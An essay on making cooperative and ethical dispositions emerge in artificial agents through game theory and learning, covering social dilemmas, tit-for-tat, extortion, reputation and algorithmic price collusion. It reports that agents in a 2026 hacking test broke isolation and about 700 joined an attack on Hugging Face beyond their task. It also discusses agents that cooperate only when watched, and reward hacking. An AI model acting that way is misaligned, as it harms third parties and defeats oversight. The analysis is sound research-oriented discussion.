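# Using game theory and developmental learning to make cooperative values emerge in artificial agents

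## What the proposal is and the ideas it rests on

Machine ethics is the study of how to make computers and robots act acceptably toward people and one another. One approach is to write down moral rules and program an agent (any program or robot that chooses actions in some environment) to follow them. Some philosophers and computer scientists prefer to set up conditions in which agents come to cooperate, and eventually to behave morally, through selection or learning. They take humans as their model, since moral behaviour arose in our species over many generations and develops in each person over some years of childhood.

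The idea is decades old. Danielson (1992), in *Artificial Morality*, built simulated robots with moral constraints that outperformed amoral competitors in a tournament of simple games. Railton (2020), in *Ethical Learning, Natural and Artificial*, went further and argued that machines with enough capacity to learn from social life could become sensitive to ethical considerations much as children do. Winning a tournament is very different from being morally sensitive, so the terms need defining. Cooperation means acting to benefit others or a group despite some immediate loss to oneself, regardless of motive. A disposition is a stable tendency to act in a certain way across situations, whatever produced it. An ethical or moral disposition (the two words mean the same here) is a tendency to detect and respond properly to harm, need, fairness and trust, including toward those who cannot reciprocate.

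The proposal draws on three bodies of theory. One is evolutionary game theory, the study of how strategies spread or die out in a population when agents copy the more successful strategies. It explains when cooperation can and cannot spread. It applies regardless of what goes on inside the agent, since a bacterium and a person can play the same strategy.

Evolutionary psychology studies the motives that evolved to sustain cooperation in humans. The usual candidates are parental attachment, sympathy, gratitude, guilt and anger at cheats, which can keep a person cooperating even when cheating would benefit them. Wallach (2007), in *Implementing moral decision making faculties in computers and robots*, reports the view that natural selection may have favoured cooperation and fairness and fixed them in the genes of even simple organisms. If so, a designer might select for similar motives in artificial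 agents or build them in. In a second article that year, Wallach (2007) raised the concern that greed may also be essential to evolution, so a designer who copies the process may get greed along with fairness.

Developmental learning theory is about how an individual child acquires moral competence. The psychologists Jean Piaget and Lawrence Kohlberg described stages in children's moral reasoning. Railton relies on more recent experiments, in which toddlers in their second year help a stranger complete a failed task without encouragement or reward, and children of three or four resist an authority's rule that they think harmful or unfair. In many societies adults give children little direct instruction, so children must acquire much of this competence in other ways. This part of the proposal descends from Alan Turing's 1950 suggestion that one might build a child's mind and then educate it.

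The three bodies of theory fit together only loosely. Proving that a strategy can take over a population does not show that the agents playing it care about one another. A baby also starts learning with evolved traits, whereas an artificial agent starts with whatever its designers gave it.

### The social dilemma

Most of the experiments in this area use social dilemmas, situations in which each agent gains by acting selfishly, yet all do worse if all do so. The best known is the prisoner's dilemma. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised it in 1950 and had two colleagues play it one hundred times in succession, and Albert Tucker later supplied the story about prison sentences, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner’s Dilemma* entry recounts. Two players each choose, without knowing the other's choice, to cooperate or to defect. A common set of payoffs runs as follows, with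 the row player's payoff first:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the other player cooperates, cooperating earns 3 and defecting earns 5. If the other player defects, cooperating earns 0 and defecting earns 1. Defecting is therefore better whatever the other player does. The other player can reason the same way, so both defect and earn 1, when they could each have earned 3 by cooperating. Taking turns exploiting each other would also earn them less than cooperating, since alternating between 5 and 0 averages 2.5 a round.

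The same payoffs also favor defection in a population. In the evolutionary version of the game, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it, members of a population play one another and those with higher payoffs "reproduce" more rapidly. Suppose that pairs form at random, that nobody remembers past partners, and that a share *p* of the population cooperates. A cooperator then earns 3*p* on average. A defector earns 5*p* + 1(1 − *p*), or 1 + 4*p*, which is always more than a cooperator earns, by 1 + *p*. With half the population cooperating, for example, cooperators average 1.5 and defectors 3. Defection therefore spreads until no cooperators remain, and the average payoff falls to 1, whereas universal cooperation would have given 3. For cooperation to evolve, something in this set-up has to change. For instance, players could meet again, or cooperators could meet each other more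 often than they would by chance.

In the stag hunt, two hunters can bring down a stag together or each go after a hare alone. With one standard set of payoffs, both get 5 for the stag and 2 if both chase hares, while a hunter who leaves for a hare gets 4 and the partner left waiting for the stag gets 1. If one hunter cooperates, the other does best by cooperating too. The only reason to defect is a lack of trust that the partner will cooperate, whereas the prisoner's dilemma also tempts players to defect against a partner who does. Hunting the stag gives a higher average payoff when the partner is more than 50% likely to join in. The stag hunt stretches the definition of a social dilemma, because selfishness is the better choice only against a partner who is expected to defect, but researchers usually study the two games together.

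The public goods game extends the problem to groups. Say four players hold 10 coins each and may put any number into a common pot, which the experimenter doubles and divides equally among all four. If everyone contributes everything, each ends with 20. But a player gets back only half a coin for each coin they contribute, so whatever the others do, a player ends with more by keeping the coin. A free rider among three full contributors ends with 25, and each contributor ends with 15. If all four keep their coins, each ends with 10.

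### How an agent comes by a disposition

To use selection, a designer starts with many programs, each with its own strategy, such as a short list of what to do after each possible outcome of the previous round. The programs play the game, and the simulation then copies the high scorers with small random changes, drops the low scorers, and repeats. No single program learns anything, so the disposition develops over generations, as nest-building did in birds.

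Reinforcement learning changes a single agent as it gains experience. The agent observes the state of its environment, acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its policy (the mapping from states to actions) to collect more reward over time. *Learning Machine Morality through Experience and Interaction* (Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi, 2023) describes how this works when two players repeat a game like the prisoner's dilemma. The state is the pair of moves from the previous round. There are four such pairs and two possible moves, so an agent using Q-learning, a common method, keeps a table of eight numbers. Each number estimates the total future reward from making one move in one state, with later rewards counting for less. After every round the agent adjusts one number toward a new estimate, which is the payoff just received plus the discounted value of the best next move. If the number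 is 10 and the new estimate is 12, a learning rate of 0.1 raises it to 10.2. The agent usually plays the move with the higher number, but occasionally plays at random to learn about alternatives.

Large problems need a neural network in place of the table, and a network can produce an estimate even for a state the agent has never encountered. Neither version solves the dilemma by itself. Tennant and colleagues note that agents that learn from the game's own payoffs often end up defecting, while people who play the same games find ways to cooperate. This is one reason researchers are interested in intrinsic rewards, which a designer builds into the agent to supplement the rewards from the environment. One example is a penalty for unequal outcomes.

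Training on text is the newest of these routes. A language model is a neural network that learns to predict text and then undergoes further training to act as an assistant or agent. The text describes a great deal of human moral life, so a network that predicts it well has to pick up regularities in how people write about promises, betrayals and apologies. Further training affects which of those regularities appear in the model's conduct. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rank the model's outputs and developers turn the rankings into a reward. Tennant and colleagues note that developers have made models' outputs less toxic this way without having to define toxicity in every possible phrasing. They also report other researchers' concern that such training may only add a safe, easily removed layer around an otherwise unaltered model.

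### Rules, learning and mixtures of the two

In *Artificial Morality*, Allen, Smit and Wallach (2005) divided the ways of building a moral machine into top-down, bottom-up and hybrid approaches. As Wallach explains the terms, a top-down system evaluates every course of action using an ethical theory or a set of rules. In a bottom-up design, the agent explores courses of action in an environment that rewards praiseworthy behaviour, or a selection process replaces this exploration. Either way, the moral goal has to be discovered. Hybrids combine explicit principles with learning.

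Researchers moved toward bottom-up approaches because they were dissatisfied with explicit rules. The standard example is Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, which tell a robot to prevent harm to humans, then to obey them, then to protect itself. Asimov wrote many stories about cases in which these laws conflict or give no clear answer. A deeper difficulty is that applying a principle to a particular case requires further judgment. Even if everyone agreed on the fundamental principles of ethics, which they do not, someone would still have to decide what counts as harm in a given case, or when circumstances have changed so much that a promise no longer binds. Railton argues that this takes a large amount of understanding that the principles themselves do not contain. His example is the philosopher W. D. Ross, whose list of moral duties comes close to common sense. Ross's duties can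 conflict, but he gave no strict rule for ranking them and ultimately relied on intuition.

Designers also cannot foresee everything. Allen, Wallach and Smit (2006), in *Why Machine Ethics?*, say that a machine with the right constraints would have a "bounded morality", behaving inoffensively as long as every situation it met fitted its designers' predictions. An agent's rules also have to work among agents with different rules. *Modeling Moral Choices in Social Dilemmas with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) warns that imposing a single theory without regard to the other agents' rules can produce exploitative or defenceless behaviour. In the payoff table above, for example, an agent that always cooperates earns 0 in every round against a defector, while the defector earns 5.

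The difficulty of applying general principles to particular cases is the harder of these objections to answer, and the better reason for turning to learning. Conflict between principles is not unique to rules. A learning agent faces the same conflicts and settles them in ways that nobody wrote down, whereas a regulator can at least read the rules.

Learning also has problems. Wallach asked how anyone would specify the survival of the "most moral", which is difficult because selection needs a criterion. Psychologists might favour raising a machine the way children grow up, and Allen and colleagues thought this might be the most practicable route, though they added that it is not very reliable at producing moral human beings. Tennant and colleagues note that learning agents need enormous amounts of experience, that the simulated world in which they get it may not match the real one, and that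 adversaries may tamper with the training data. They also list reward hacking, in which an agent collects the reward without doing what the designer meant to encourage.

For these reasons, Tennant and colleagues favour hybrids, which they place along a continuum from rules to learning. Near the rule-based end, a supervising program removes forbidden actions from a learning agent's options before the agent chooses. In the middle, a designer turns a moral principle into an intrinsic reward, and the agent learns how to earn it. Closer to the learning end is Constitutional AI, in which one language model judges another's outputs against written principles and the judgments become the reward. Even at the far learning end, where the agent's policy may emerge from the process, a designer has already set the measure of a good policy by choosing the game, the payoffs and the criterion for copying.

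### What counts as success

Allen and colleagues discuss a possible Moral Turing Test, in which a judge reads paired descriptions of a human's and a machine's morally significant actions and tries to identify the machine. The machine fails if the judge succeeds more often than chance. They concede that matching humans may be too low a standard.

Railton's more useful standard is a "robust, reliable capacity" to notice the ethically relevant features of situations, actions, agents and outcomes, and to respond to them appropriately. The standard does not require feelings. In Railton's view, a machine could meet it by modelling other agents' goals and giving those goals weight in their own right when it makes decisions. People will disagree about what is appropriate in hard cases, but many of the skills he has in mind, such as understanding the needs of someone unlike oneself, count as ethical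 competence under almost any widely held ethical theory.

A good score in one game falls short of this standard in several ways. First, the agent has almost nothing to detect, because the moves are already labelled and the payoffs already measured. A care robot in a hospital, by contrast, would have to work out for itself that a patient's silence is a sign of distress.

The cooperation may also depend entirely on the payoffs. For example, an agent may learn to hunt stag with a reliable partner when the stag pays 5 and leaving to catch a hare pays 4. If the 4 rises to 6, the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma. An agent that is still learning from its payoffs may well abandon its partner, while one that has stopped learning will keep cooperating, even with a partner who now exploits it. The agent isn't responding to anything ethically relevant in either case, although it always cooperated before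 the change.

Another issue is transfer, which means that a disposition learned in some situations also appears in different ones. A Q-learning agent that stores only eight numbers, all about the last round of one game, has no entry for a new situation such as meeting a stranger in need. A neural network will produce some output for the new situation, but it may be a poor one. Tennant and colleagues want designers to evaluate learning agents in many kinds of scenario, because an agent can earn the highest possible reward on a set of test problems without having learned a safe policy.

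## When a cooperative disposition is also an ethical one

An agent that cooperated in every test its designers could devise might still fall short of Railton's standard, depending on whom it cooperated with and why. This is difficult to judge partly because researchers use "cooperation" and "altruism" to mean several different things, and it is easy to mistake a result about one of them for a result about another.

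### Four senses of cooperation and altruism

The least demanding sense is cooperative behaviour, whatever the motive. Bryson (2015), in *Artificial Intelligence and Pro-Social Behaviour*, uses much the same definition as the previous section, and by that definition even yeast cooperates. Yeast cells can only absorb food that is already digested, so they release digestive enzymes into their surroundings. Making the enzymes uses up resources, and a strain that makes fewer still shares in the food. More cooperation isn't always better for the yeast. The population uses its food most efficiently when it contains both strains, because one makes more enzyme than the population needs and the other makes too little.

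Biological altruism lowers an organism's own fitness, which is roughly the number of offspring it can expect to leave. Whether an act counts as altruistic depends on when one measures the loss. A monkey that spends ten minutes grooming another loses time it could have spent feeding, but it may gain over its lifetime if the other monkey returns the favour. Bryson measures the loss at the time of the act. Some biologists and philosophers reserve "altruistic" for actions that leave the individual worse off over its whole life, which she says never happens in nature. In an evolutionary simulation, the equivalent of fitness is the number of copies a program leaves in the next generation. A single agent that learns from rewards has no offspring, so fitness doesn't apply to it unless someone is copying and deleting agents.

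Psychological altruism is the motive of wanting another's good for its own sake. A parent who sits up all night with a sick child has this motive, even though caring for children raises the parent's fitness. A donor who gives to charity only to impress colleagues lacks it, though the charity gets the same money.

Moral judgment means taking an action to be right or wrong, including one's own actions and those that affect only strangers. It is separable from everything described above. For example, someone living under a dictatorship may inform on the neighbours out of fear while judging that it is wrong, and the yeast cooperates without making any moral judgment.

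Experiments with simple games measure cooperative behaviour, and evolutionary simulations also measure something like fitness. Neither measures motives or judgments directly. An ethical disposition, as defined earlier, requires more than cooperative behaviour, but it doesn't require the agent to say what is right or wrong.

### Morality as cooperation

Some researchers think that cooperation and morality are much closer than these distinctions suggest. Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse (2019), in *Is It Good to Cooperate?*, argue that morality simply is a collection of solutions, some biological and some cultural, to the problems of cooperation that keep arising in human life. They start from the theory of non-zero-sum games, meaning games in which both sides can gain. The social dilemma is only one such game. Curry and colleagues distinguish seven types of cooperation and match each to a moral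 value:

| Problem | Behaviour that helps to solve it | Moral value |
|---|---|---|
| Allocating resources to relatives | Caring for offspring, helping family | Family values |
| Coordinating for mutual advantage | Favouring one's group, adopting local conventions | Group loyalty |
| Exchanging favours without being exploited | Returning favours, taking revenge, making amends | Reciprocity |
| Settling a contest without a ruinous fight | Displaying strength and courage | Bravery |
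| Settling a contest without a ruinous fight | Deferring to the stronger party | Respect |
| Dividing a disputed resource | Compromising, sharing equally | Fairness |
| Deciding who keeps a resource | Leaving it with whoever had it first | Property rights |

Bravery is listed as a cooperative virtue, though it looks out of place, on the reasoning that when two rivals display their fighting ability and the weaker one gives way, both avoid the injuries of a real fight.

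Curry and colleagues predict that people in every culture will regard all seven kinds of behaviour as morally good. They tested this by searching ethnographic records of 60 societies for passages in which people approved or disapproved of the behaviours. The judgments they found were uniformly positive. Most of the seven values appeared in most of the societies, and they appeared equally often in every region of the world. Earlier surveys they review also support the prediction. For example, loyalty to the local community was moderate to especially high in 77 of the 83 cultures with data.

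This is good evidence that moral values do not vary without limit, but much weaker evidence that morality consists only of the seven behaviours studied. The study asked whether people approved of those behaviours, so it could not show that societies have no other moral values. Moral foundations theory, a rival account, treats care as a basic part of morality. Curry and colleagues instead regard "care" as a generic term that lumps together behaviours with different origins, and they predict that it will not form a moral domain of its own. On their view, a hospital robot's concern for a distressed patient would have to count as family feeling, group loyalty, exchange or one of the others, none of which obviously covers concern for a stranger who will never be able to repay the help.

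The surveys also record what people approve of, which may differ from what they ought to approve of. For example, 48 of 80 cultures prescribed revenge, which Curry and colleagues count under reciprocity. An agent given all seven values would share fairly, but it would also avenge injuries and defer to superiors. Surveys of approval can't settle whether it would be good to build such an agent.

### Do evolutionary models explain morality?

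Sceptics doubt that models of evolving strategies are about morality at all. Their main target was the work of the philosopher Brian Skyrms, who in the 1990s used evolutionary game theory to study the origins of justice. In one of his games, two players each demand a share of a cake. They get what they asked for if the demands add up to no more than the whole cake, and otherwise they get nothing.

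Suppose each player can demand a third, a half or two-thirds of a cake. If everyone demands half, everyone gets half. A newcomer who demands two-thirds gets nothing, and one who demands a third gets only a third, so equal division is stable. The population can also get stuck with half its members demanding a third and the other half two-thirds. Both types then average a third of a cake, while a newcomer who demands half succeeds only against those who demand a third and averages a quarter. From most starting points, though, populations in this kind of model end up dividing the cake equally.

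The philosopher Justin D'Arms asked what such a result explains. If it explains a pattern of behaviour, calling that pattern "justice" is misleading, because humans share it with bees. As an explanation of human morality, it leaves out guilt, resentment and the other things that keep people to moral norms. The model even seems to make guilt unnecessary, because an agent that noticed how much it lost by demanding too much would correct itself without feeling guilty. Philip Kitcher, another philosopher, similarly objected that human morality includes a structure of concepts and attitudes toward wrongdoers that the models lack.

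J. McKenzie Alexander, who had built many such models himself, took the criticism further. He argued that adding more psychology would not help, because one can always read the resulting program as a description of behaviour alone. The residents of an imaginary town might recite a rule every morning that tells them to punish anyone who takes more than half, and to drop the rule if neighbours without it are doing better. If they punished exactly when we would, a model of punishment would fit them as well as it fits us, even though they punish only because they have worked out that it pays.

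A defender of the models can answer by first saying what morality is. According to one family of philosophical theories, moral concepts are essentially tied to emotions such as anger and guilt. Psychologists often describe an emotion by what triggers it and what it inclines a person to do, and a program can represent both. In one such model, agents in a network play the prisoner's dilemma with their neighbours. Ordinary agents copy whichever strategy earns more. Other agents have a simple version of anger. They suffer an extra loss when a partner defects against them, sometimes give up some of their own payoff to punish that partner, and switch to defection only if the gain exceeds a threshold. The modeller then asks how far this mechanism spreads. This can differ from how often agents cooperate, because an agent with the mechanism may still defect, much as the frightened informer acts against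 conscience, and a population in which everyone cooperates may contain many agents without it.

This is a fair answer to Alexander's claim that no model could do better. The mechanism influences choices without fixing them, and a description of the moves alone would leave out a working part of the program. No such model can show that an agent feels angry, but Railton's standard does not require feelings. The more serious gap is that only a defection against the agent itself triggers this kind of anger, so the agent does not react when one neighbour cheats another. A modeller who wanted something closer to morality would have to add concern for third parties and then show that this concern also spreads.

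People who train agents should count cooperative moves but also, where possible, find out what produces them. This is easy with the simplest Q-learning agents and much harder with neural networks. If a simple Q-learning agent's only rewards are its own winnings, nothing in its table could count as concern for another player.

### Moral agents and responsible people

Bryson also questions whether machines can be moral agents, meaning parties whom a society holds responsible for what they do. She defines intelligence as the capacity to act appropriately in real time in response to a perceived environment, and this capacity does not bring responsibility with it. Plants pursue goals and adjust to their surroundings, but nobody holds them accountable, and a calculator does arithmetic without having any goals. She prefers to see artificial intelligence as an extension of human agency. For example,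 a person who types a query into an internet search engine is the one acting, even though the search takes a great deal of machine intelligence.

This objection does not rule out ethical dispositions in the sense used here. A guide dog can be reliably careful of its owner's safety, even though no court would hold the dog responsible for an accident. The objection does count against inferring that a robot that has learned to behave well is answerable for its behaviour. A company whose robot injures someone should not be able to escape liability by blaming how the robot learned to behave.

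### Cartels, gangs and other hard cases

Two petrol stations on the same road could each win customers by undercutting the other, but both earn more if both keep prices high than if both cut them. For the owners this is a prisoner's dilemma in which keeping prices high is the cooperative move, but the payoff table leaves out the drivers who pay those prices.

Learning programs can end up in the same position without being told to collude. Calvano, Calzolari, Denicolò and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, had Q-learning agents set prices repeatedly in a simulated market. The agents could not send messages, and each learned only from its own profits, yet they settled on prices above the competitive level. When the researchers forced one agent to cut its price, its rival responded by cutting its own, and both then gradually returned to high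 prices. If two farmers sharing a well retaliated and reconciled in this way, it would look like a healthy way to protect a common resource.

Those agents needed very long training in a stable market, which made it doubtful that real firms would see the same result, but agents built on language models do not need that training. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) found that such agents quickly reached prices above the competitive level in simulated markets, and that innocuous-looking changes to the wording of their instructions could substantially affect how high prices went. Neither experiment measures how common such pricing is in real markets, but both are clear cases in which better cooperation among agents harmed everyone else.

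Curry and colleagues respond to cases like this by arguing that cooperation is morally bad only when it undermines some larger form of cooperation, as when thieves loyally work together to rob a bank. Conversely, an employee who disobeys her boss to report a crime refuses to cooperate on a small scale in order to cooperate on a larger one. This handles the cartel reasonably well, since price-fixing harms a market on which many more people depend. But it also means that one cannot tell whether cooperation is good by looking only at the cooperators, because somebody has to decide who belongs to the larger group.

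A loyal gang illustrates the same point about character. Its members may divide the loot fairly, return favours, take risks for one another and obey their leader, which covers five of the seven values in the table. A researcher who studied only their dealings with each other would rate them very highly. People may have evolved to favour their own group, so an agent modelled on human cooperation could easily acquire the same favouritism along with the cooperative values.

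Hundreds of AI agents behaved similarly in July 2026, during an OpenAI test of their hacking abilities. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, a report by the AI evaluation organisation METR, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated made contact with one another. About 700 of them then joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to get information for the group, and agents joined the attack even though they recognised that it was outside their assignment.

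By the behavioural definition, the agents that took those risks were cooperating, even though doing so left them somewhat worse off. This does not show that they were loyal or cared about each other, since a shared interest in passing the test could also explain much of what they did. Whatever their motive, their willingness to help one another did nothing to protect Hugging Face. An ethical disposition requires an agent both to notice that an action is out of bounds and to hold back from it.

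A different problem is an agent that cooperates only when someone is watching. Take the prisoner's dilemma from the previous section, in which defecting against a cooperator earns 5 and cooperating earns 3, and suppose that a player caught defecting loses 4. If the chance of being caught is *q*, defecting against a cooperator earns 5 − 4*q* on average, which is less than 3 when *q* is above one half. Against a defector, cooperating earns 0 and defecting earns 1 − 4*q* on average, so cooperating is better when *q* is above one quarter. An agent that cares only about its own payoff will therefore cooperate with everyone as long as it expects to be caught more than half the time. In a fully monitored trial, its record will be identical to that of an agent that would never cheat, and the two records will diverge when the monitoring stops.

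The hardest case for equating morality with cooperation is a being with nothing to offer in return, such as an abandoned infant, an injured wild animal, or a patient with advanced dementia and no family. If helping lowers the agent's payoff by 1, spares the other a loss of 10, and brings no repayment, an agent that learns from its own payoff will learn not to help. A theorist of morality as cooperation could say that helping the helpless earns a good reputation, but that reason disappears if nobody finds out. The theorist could also say that the patient still belongs to the community, but that reason does not apply to the animal. Most people would still say that the need itself is a reason to help, and the definition of an ethical disposition used here reflects that view.

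### Four questions for the experiments

These cases suggest four questions to ask whenever researchers report that agents have learned to cooperate.

- Who is included? An experimenter can add a bystander who loses 10 whenever both players in a prisoner's dilemma cooperate. Mutual cooperation then earns the players 6 between them but leaves the three parties with a total of −4, while mutual defection leaves them with 2. An agent that knows this and keeps cooperating has a perfect cooperation rate and is behaving like a member of a cartel. In such a game the ethical move may well be to defect.

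- Does the disposition hold unobserved? The experimenter has to compare trials in which the agent expects someone to check its behaviour with trials in which it does not. This is easy with a simple program that receives a signal for "observed". It is much harder with an agent capable of working out that a supposedly private situation is a test.

- Does it hold when defection pays? The experimenter can raise the reward for defecting from 5 to 6, then 10, then 50, and record where the agent gives way. Humans have breaking points too, so the useful result is how much temptation the disposition withstands. The agent must be able to notice the new payoffs for the result to mean anything.

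- Does it track harm and need, or only payoff? Here the agent's own reward should stay fixed while the consequences for someone else change. If an agent acts in the same way whether its choice costs a stranger 1 or 100, it is not responding to harm. An agent whose designers have added other players' payoffs to its reward could pass this version easily. In a more demanding version the agent would have to discover the need for itself, as a care robot would with a silent patient.

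## Reciprocity: how self-interested agents come to cooperate

David Hume described two neighbouring grain farmers whose crops ripen a day apart. Both would gain by working together on each harvest, but the farmer who gets help first has no selfish reason to return it the next day. The other farmer foresees this and stays at home, so both lose grain. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, this is a prisoner's dilemma even though the farmers act one after the other. The prospect of further harvests can change the outcome, because a farmer who doesn't return help this year may have to work alone next year.

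Reciprocity means deciding whether to help others based on how they have behaved. In direct reciprocity, people help those who have helped them, while in indirect reciprocity they help those who have helped others. Neither requires concern for the other party, so reciprocity can produce cooperation even among entirely selfish agents.

The players must not know which round will be the last. If they know the tenth round is final, neither has anything to lose by defecting in it. They will also defect in the ninth, since cooperating there cannot affect the tenth, and so on back to the start. John Nash saw the importance of this when he commented on a draft of Flood and Dresher's report on their experiment. He described a strategy, now called grim trigger, of cooperating until the other player defects and then defecting forever, and noted that two players who use it in a game with no fixed end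 are in equilibrium, meaning that neither can gain by changing strategy alone.

### Axelrod's tournaments

Around 1980 the political scientist Robert Axelrod invited researchers to submit programs to play the repeated prisoner's dilemma against one another. The simplest program, Anatol Rapoport's tit-for-tat, won. It cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move. Axelrod published the results and then held a second, much larger tournament, which tit-for-tat also won.

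A tit-for-tat player never finishes a match ahead of its partner, because it never defects first. It won on total points because it reached mutual cooperation with many partners and lost very little to the rest. Axelrod concluded that successful programs tended to be nice (they did not defect first), provocable (they retaliated after a defection) and forgiving (they went back to cooperating afterwards). Being easy to understand also helped. An encyclopedia article, *The evolution of cooperation*, recounts his finding that many complicated entries did badly because they made wrong inferences about their opponents.

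Whether a strategy wins a tournament depends on which other strategies enter. A more general test is whether a population of tit-for-tat players can resist newcomers with other strategies.

### When tit-for-tat resists invasion

Suppose the payoffs are still 5, 3, 1 and 0, and each round is followed by another with probability *w*. Two tit-for-tat players then each expect to earn 3 + 3*w* + 3*w*² + ... = 3/(1 − *w*).

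Tit-for-tat reacts only to the last move, so a would-be exploiter has just two patterns to consider:

- Defecting in every round earns 5 once and 1 from then on, or 5 + *w*/(1 − *w*) in total. This is no better than cooperating if *w* is at least 1/2.
- Alternating between defection and cooperation earns 5, 0, 5, 0 and so on, or 5/(1 − *w*²). This is no better than cooperating if *w* is at least 2/3.

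Tit-for-tat therefore resists invasion when the chance of another round is at least 2/3, which makes the average match at least three rounds long.

Tit-for-tat has more trouble getting started in a population of defectors. With *w* at 0.9, matches last ten rounds on average, and the expected totals are as follows.

| | Against tit-for-tat | Against a constant defector |
|---|---|---|
| **Tit-for-tat earns** | 30 | 9 |
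| **A constant defector earns** | 14 | 10 |

A single tit-for-tat player among defectors earns 9 per match, slightly less than the 10 that defectors earn against each other. But if a share *x* of the population plays tit-for-tat and pairs form at random, tit-for-tat earns 9 + 21*x* on average and defection earns 10 + 4*x*, so tit-for-tat does better once *x* exceeds 1/17, or about 6%. If tit-for-tat players live near one another, even a tiny group can grow, as long as its members play more than 1/21 of their matches among themselves.

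This stability can break down. Players who always cooperate also earn 30 against tit-for-tat, so selection doesn't stop their numbers from drifting upward. If they become common, defectors can return, because a defector earns 50 in a ten-round match against a player who never retaliates.

### Coping with mistakes

These calculations assume that nobody makes mistakes. Suppose two tit-for-tat players are cooperating and one defects by accident. The partner retaliates in the next round, while the first player cooperates again, and the two then take turns defecting. Each player averages 2.5 per round until another mistake either restores cooperation or leaves both defecting. If mistakes are rare but the game goes on long enough, the pair spends a quarter of its time in mutual cooperation, half in alternating retaliation and a quarter in mutual defection, for an average of 2.25. Making mistakes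 rarer delays the first breakdown but doesn't change this long-run average.

Generous tit-for-tat breaks the cycle by sometimes cooperating after a defection, but forgiving too often rewards defection. An agent that defects once against a cooperator gains 2, then loses 3 in the next round if its partner retaliates. If the partner forgives with probability *g*, the expected loss is 3(1 − *g*), so defecting brings a net gain when *g* exceeds one third.

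A win-stay-lose-shift player repeats its last move if that move earned 5 or 3 and switches if it earned 1 or 0. After an accidental defection, the offender has earned 5 and defects again, while the victim has earned 0 and switches to defection. Both now earn 1, so both switch, and they are cooperating again two rounds after the mistake. However, a constant defector can exploit this rule, because the win-stay-lose-shift player cooperates every other round. The defector averages 3 per round, as much as each player in a cooperating pair.

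The table gives each strategy's chance of cooperating after each possible outcome. Another strategy, Forgiver, withholds cooperation for one round after being exploited.

| Strategy | Both cooperated | Only the partner defected | Only the player defected | Both defected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Generous tit-for-tat | 1 | 1/3 | 1 | 1/3 |
| Win-stay-lose-shift | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
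| Forgiver | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Which of these strategies works best depends on details of the game. In simulations from *Evolving general cooperation with a Bayesian theory of mind* (Kleiman-Weiner, Vientós and colleagues, 2025), win-stay-lose-shift was the most common simple strategy when players moved at the same time, and Forgiver was the most common when they took turns. The simple cooperative strategies all broke down once players made mistakes more than about 10% of the time.

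Win-stay-lose-shift also exploits the most harmless players, those who always cooperate. If it defects against one of them by accident, it earns 5 and keeps defecting. This is ethically unattractive, but it helps the strategy survive because it stops unconditional cooperators from building up in the population and letting defectors back in.

### Extortion

In 2012 the physicists William Press and Freeman Dyson discovered zero-determinant strategies. *From extortion to generosity, evolution in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Stewart and Plotkin, 2013) explains that these strategies let a player enforce a linear relationship between the two players' scores, whatever the other player does. An extortioner uses this to claim a fixed, larger share of the gains from cooperation.

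For example, suppose that a player cooperates with probability 8/9 after mutual cooperation, 1/2 after being exploited, 1/3 after exploiting the partner, and never after mutual defection. Mutual defection pays 1 per round, and over a long match the player's average gain above that will be twice its partner's. Against a partner who always cooperates, the player cooperates three quarters of the time and averages 3.5, while the partner averages 2.25. The partner can lower the extortioner's score by defecting more, but this also lowers its own. A partner that learns only to maximise its own score will therefore end up cooperating fully, even though the extortioner gains more.

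Extortion fails against strategies that keep the two scores nearly equal, such as tit-for-tat. The only equal scores that fit the extortioner's formula are 1 each, so both players end up defecting. Two extortioners also end up with 1 each. An extortioner can therefore gain from compliant partners, but a population of extortioners scores no higher than a population of defectors. Extortion matters for artificial agents because a player that cooperates often can still be systematically taking advantage of its partner.

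### Reputation

Strangers who will never meet again cannot use direct reciprocity, but they may know something about each other's past. Suppose that helping lowers the helper's payoff by *c* and raises the recipient's by *b*, that everyone helps unless they know the other person is a defector, and that they know a given person's record with probability *q*. Someone who always helps gains *b* and loses *c*. A defector loses nothing but gains *b* only when the record is unknown, for an average of (1 − *q*)*b*. Helping is therefore better when *q* is greater than *c*/*b*. If *c* is 1 and *b* is 3, people need to know each other's records more than a third of the time.

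The condition assumes that records are fair, which is difficult to arrange. Someone who refuses to help a known cheat has done what the system requires, but an observer who only counts refusals will record it as selfishness. Others will then refuse to help the person who refused, and they will be recorded as selfish too. To judge a refusal correctly, an observer has to know what the refuser believed about the person they refused.

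### Gauthier's constraint and Danielson's programs

The philosopher David Gauthier thought that tit-for-tat had little to do with morality, because an entirely selfish player can adopt it if they are patient. He wanted to show that it can be rational to cooperate even in a single encounter, and proposed a strategy he called constrained maximization. A constrained maximizer cooperates with anyone who would cooperate in return and defects against everyone else. This strategy can only benefit the player if people can see one another's dispositions. Gauthier called a player whose intentions are completely visible "transparent", and the usual defence of his argument is that humans are at least "translucent", meaning that their intentions are partly visible.

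The earlier payoffs show how much visibility the argument requires. Suppose half of a population is constrained and the other half maximises. Two constrained players recognise each other with probability *p* and earn 3 each; otherwise they both defect and earn 1. A maximiser fools a constrained player with probability *q*, in which case the maximiser earns 5 and the constrained player earns 0; otherwise both earn 1. Constrained players then average 1 + *p* − *q*/2 and maximisers average 1 + 2*q*. Constrained players therefore do better only if they recognise each other more than 2.5 times as often as maximisers fool them (*p* > 2.5*q*).

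Danielson's simulated robots were computer programs built on this idea. Programs can be fully transparent to each other, because one program can read another's code and even run it before choosing a move. A program's strategy is also fixed in its code, which answers a common objection to Gauthier, that a person who intends to cooperate could change their mind when the time comes to act.

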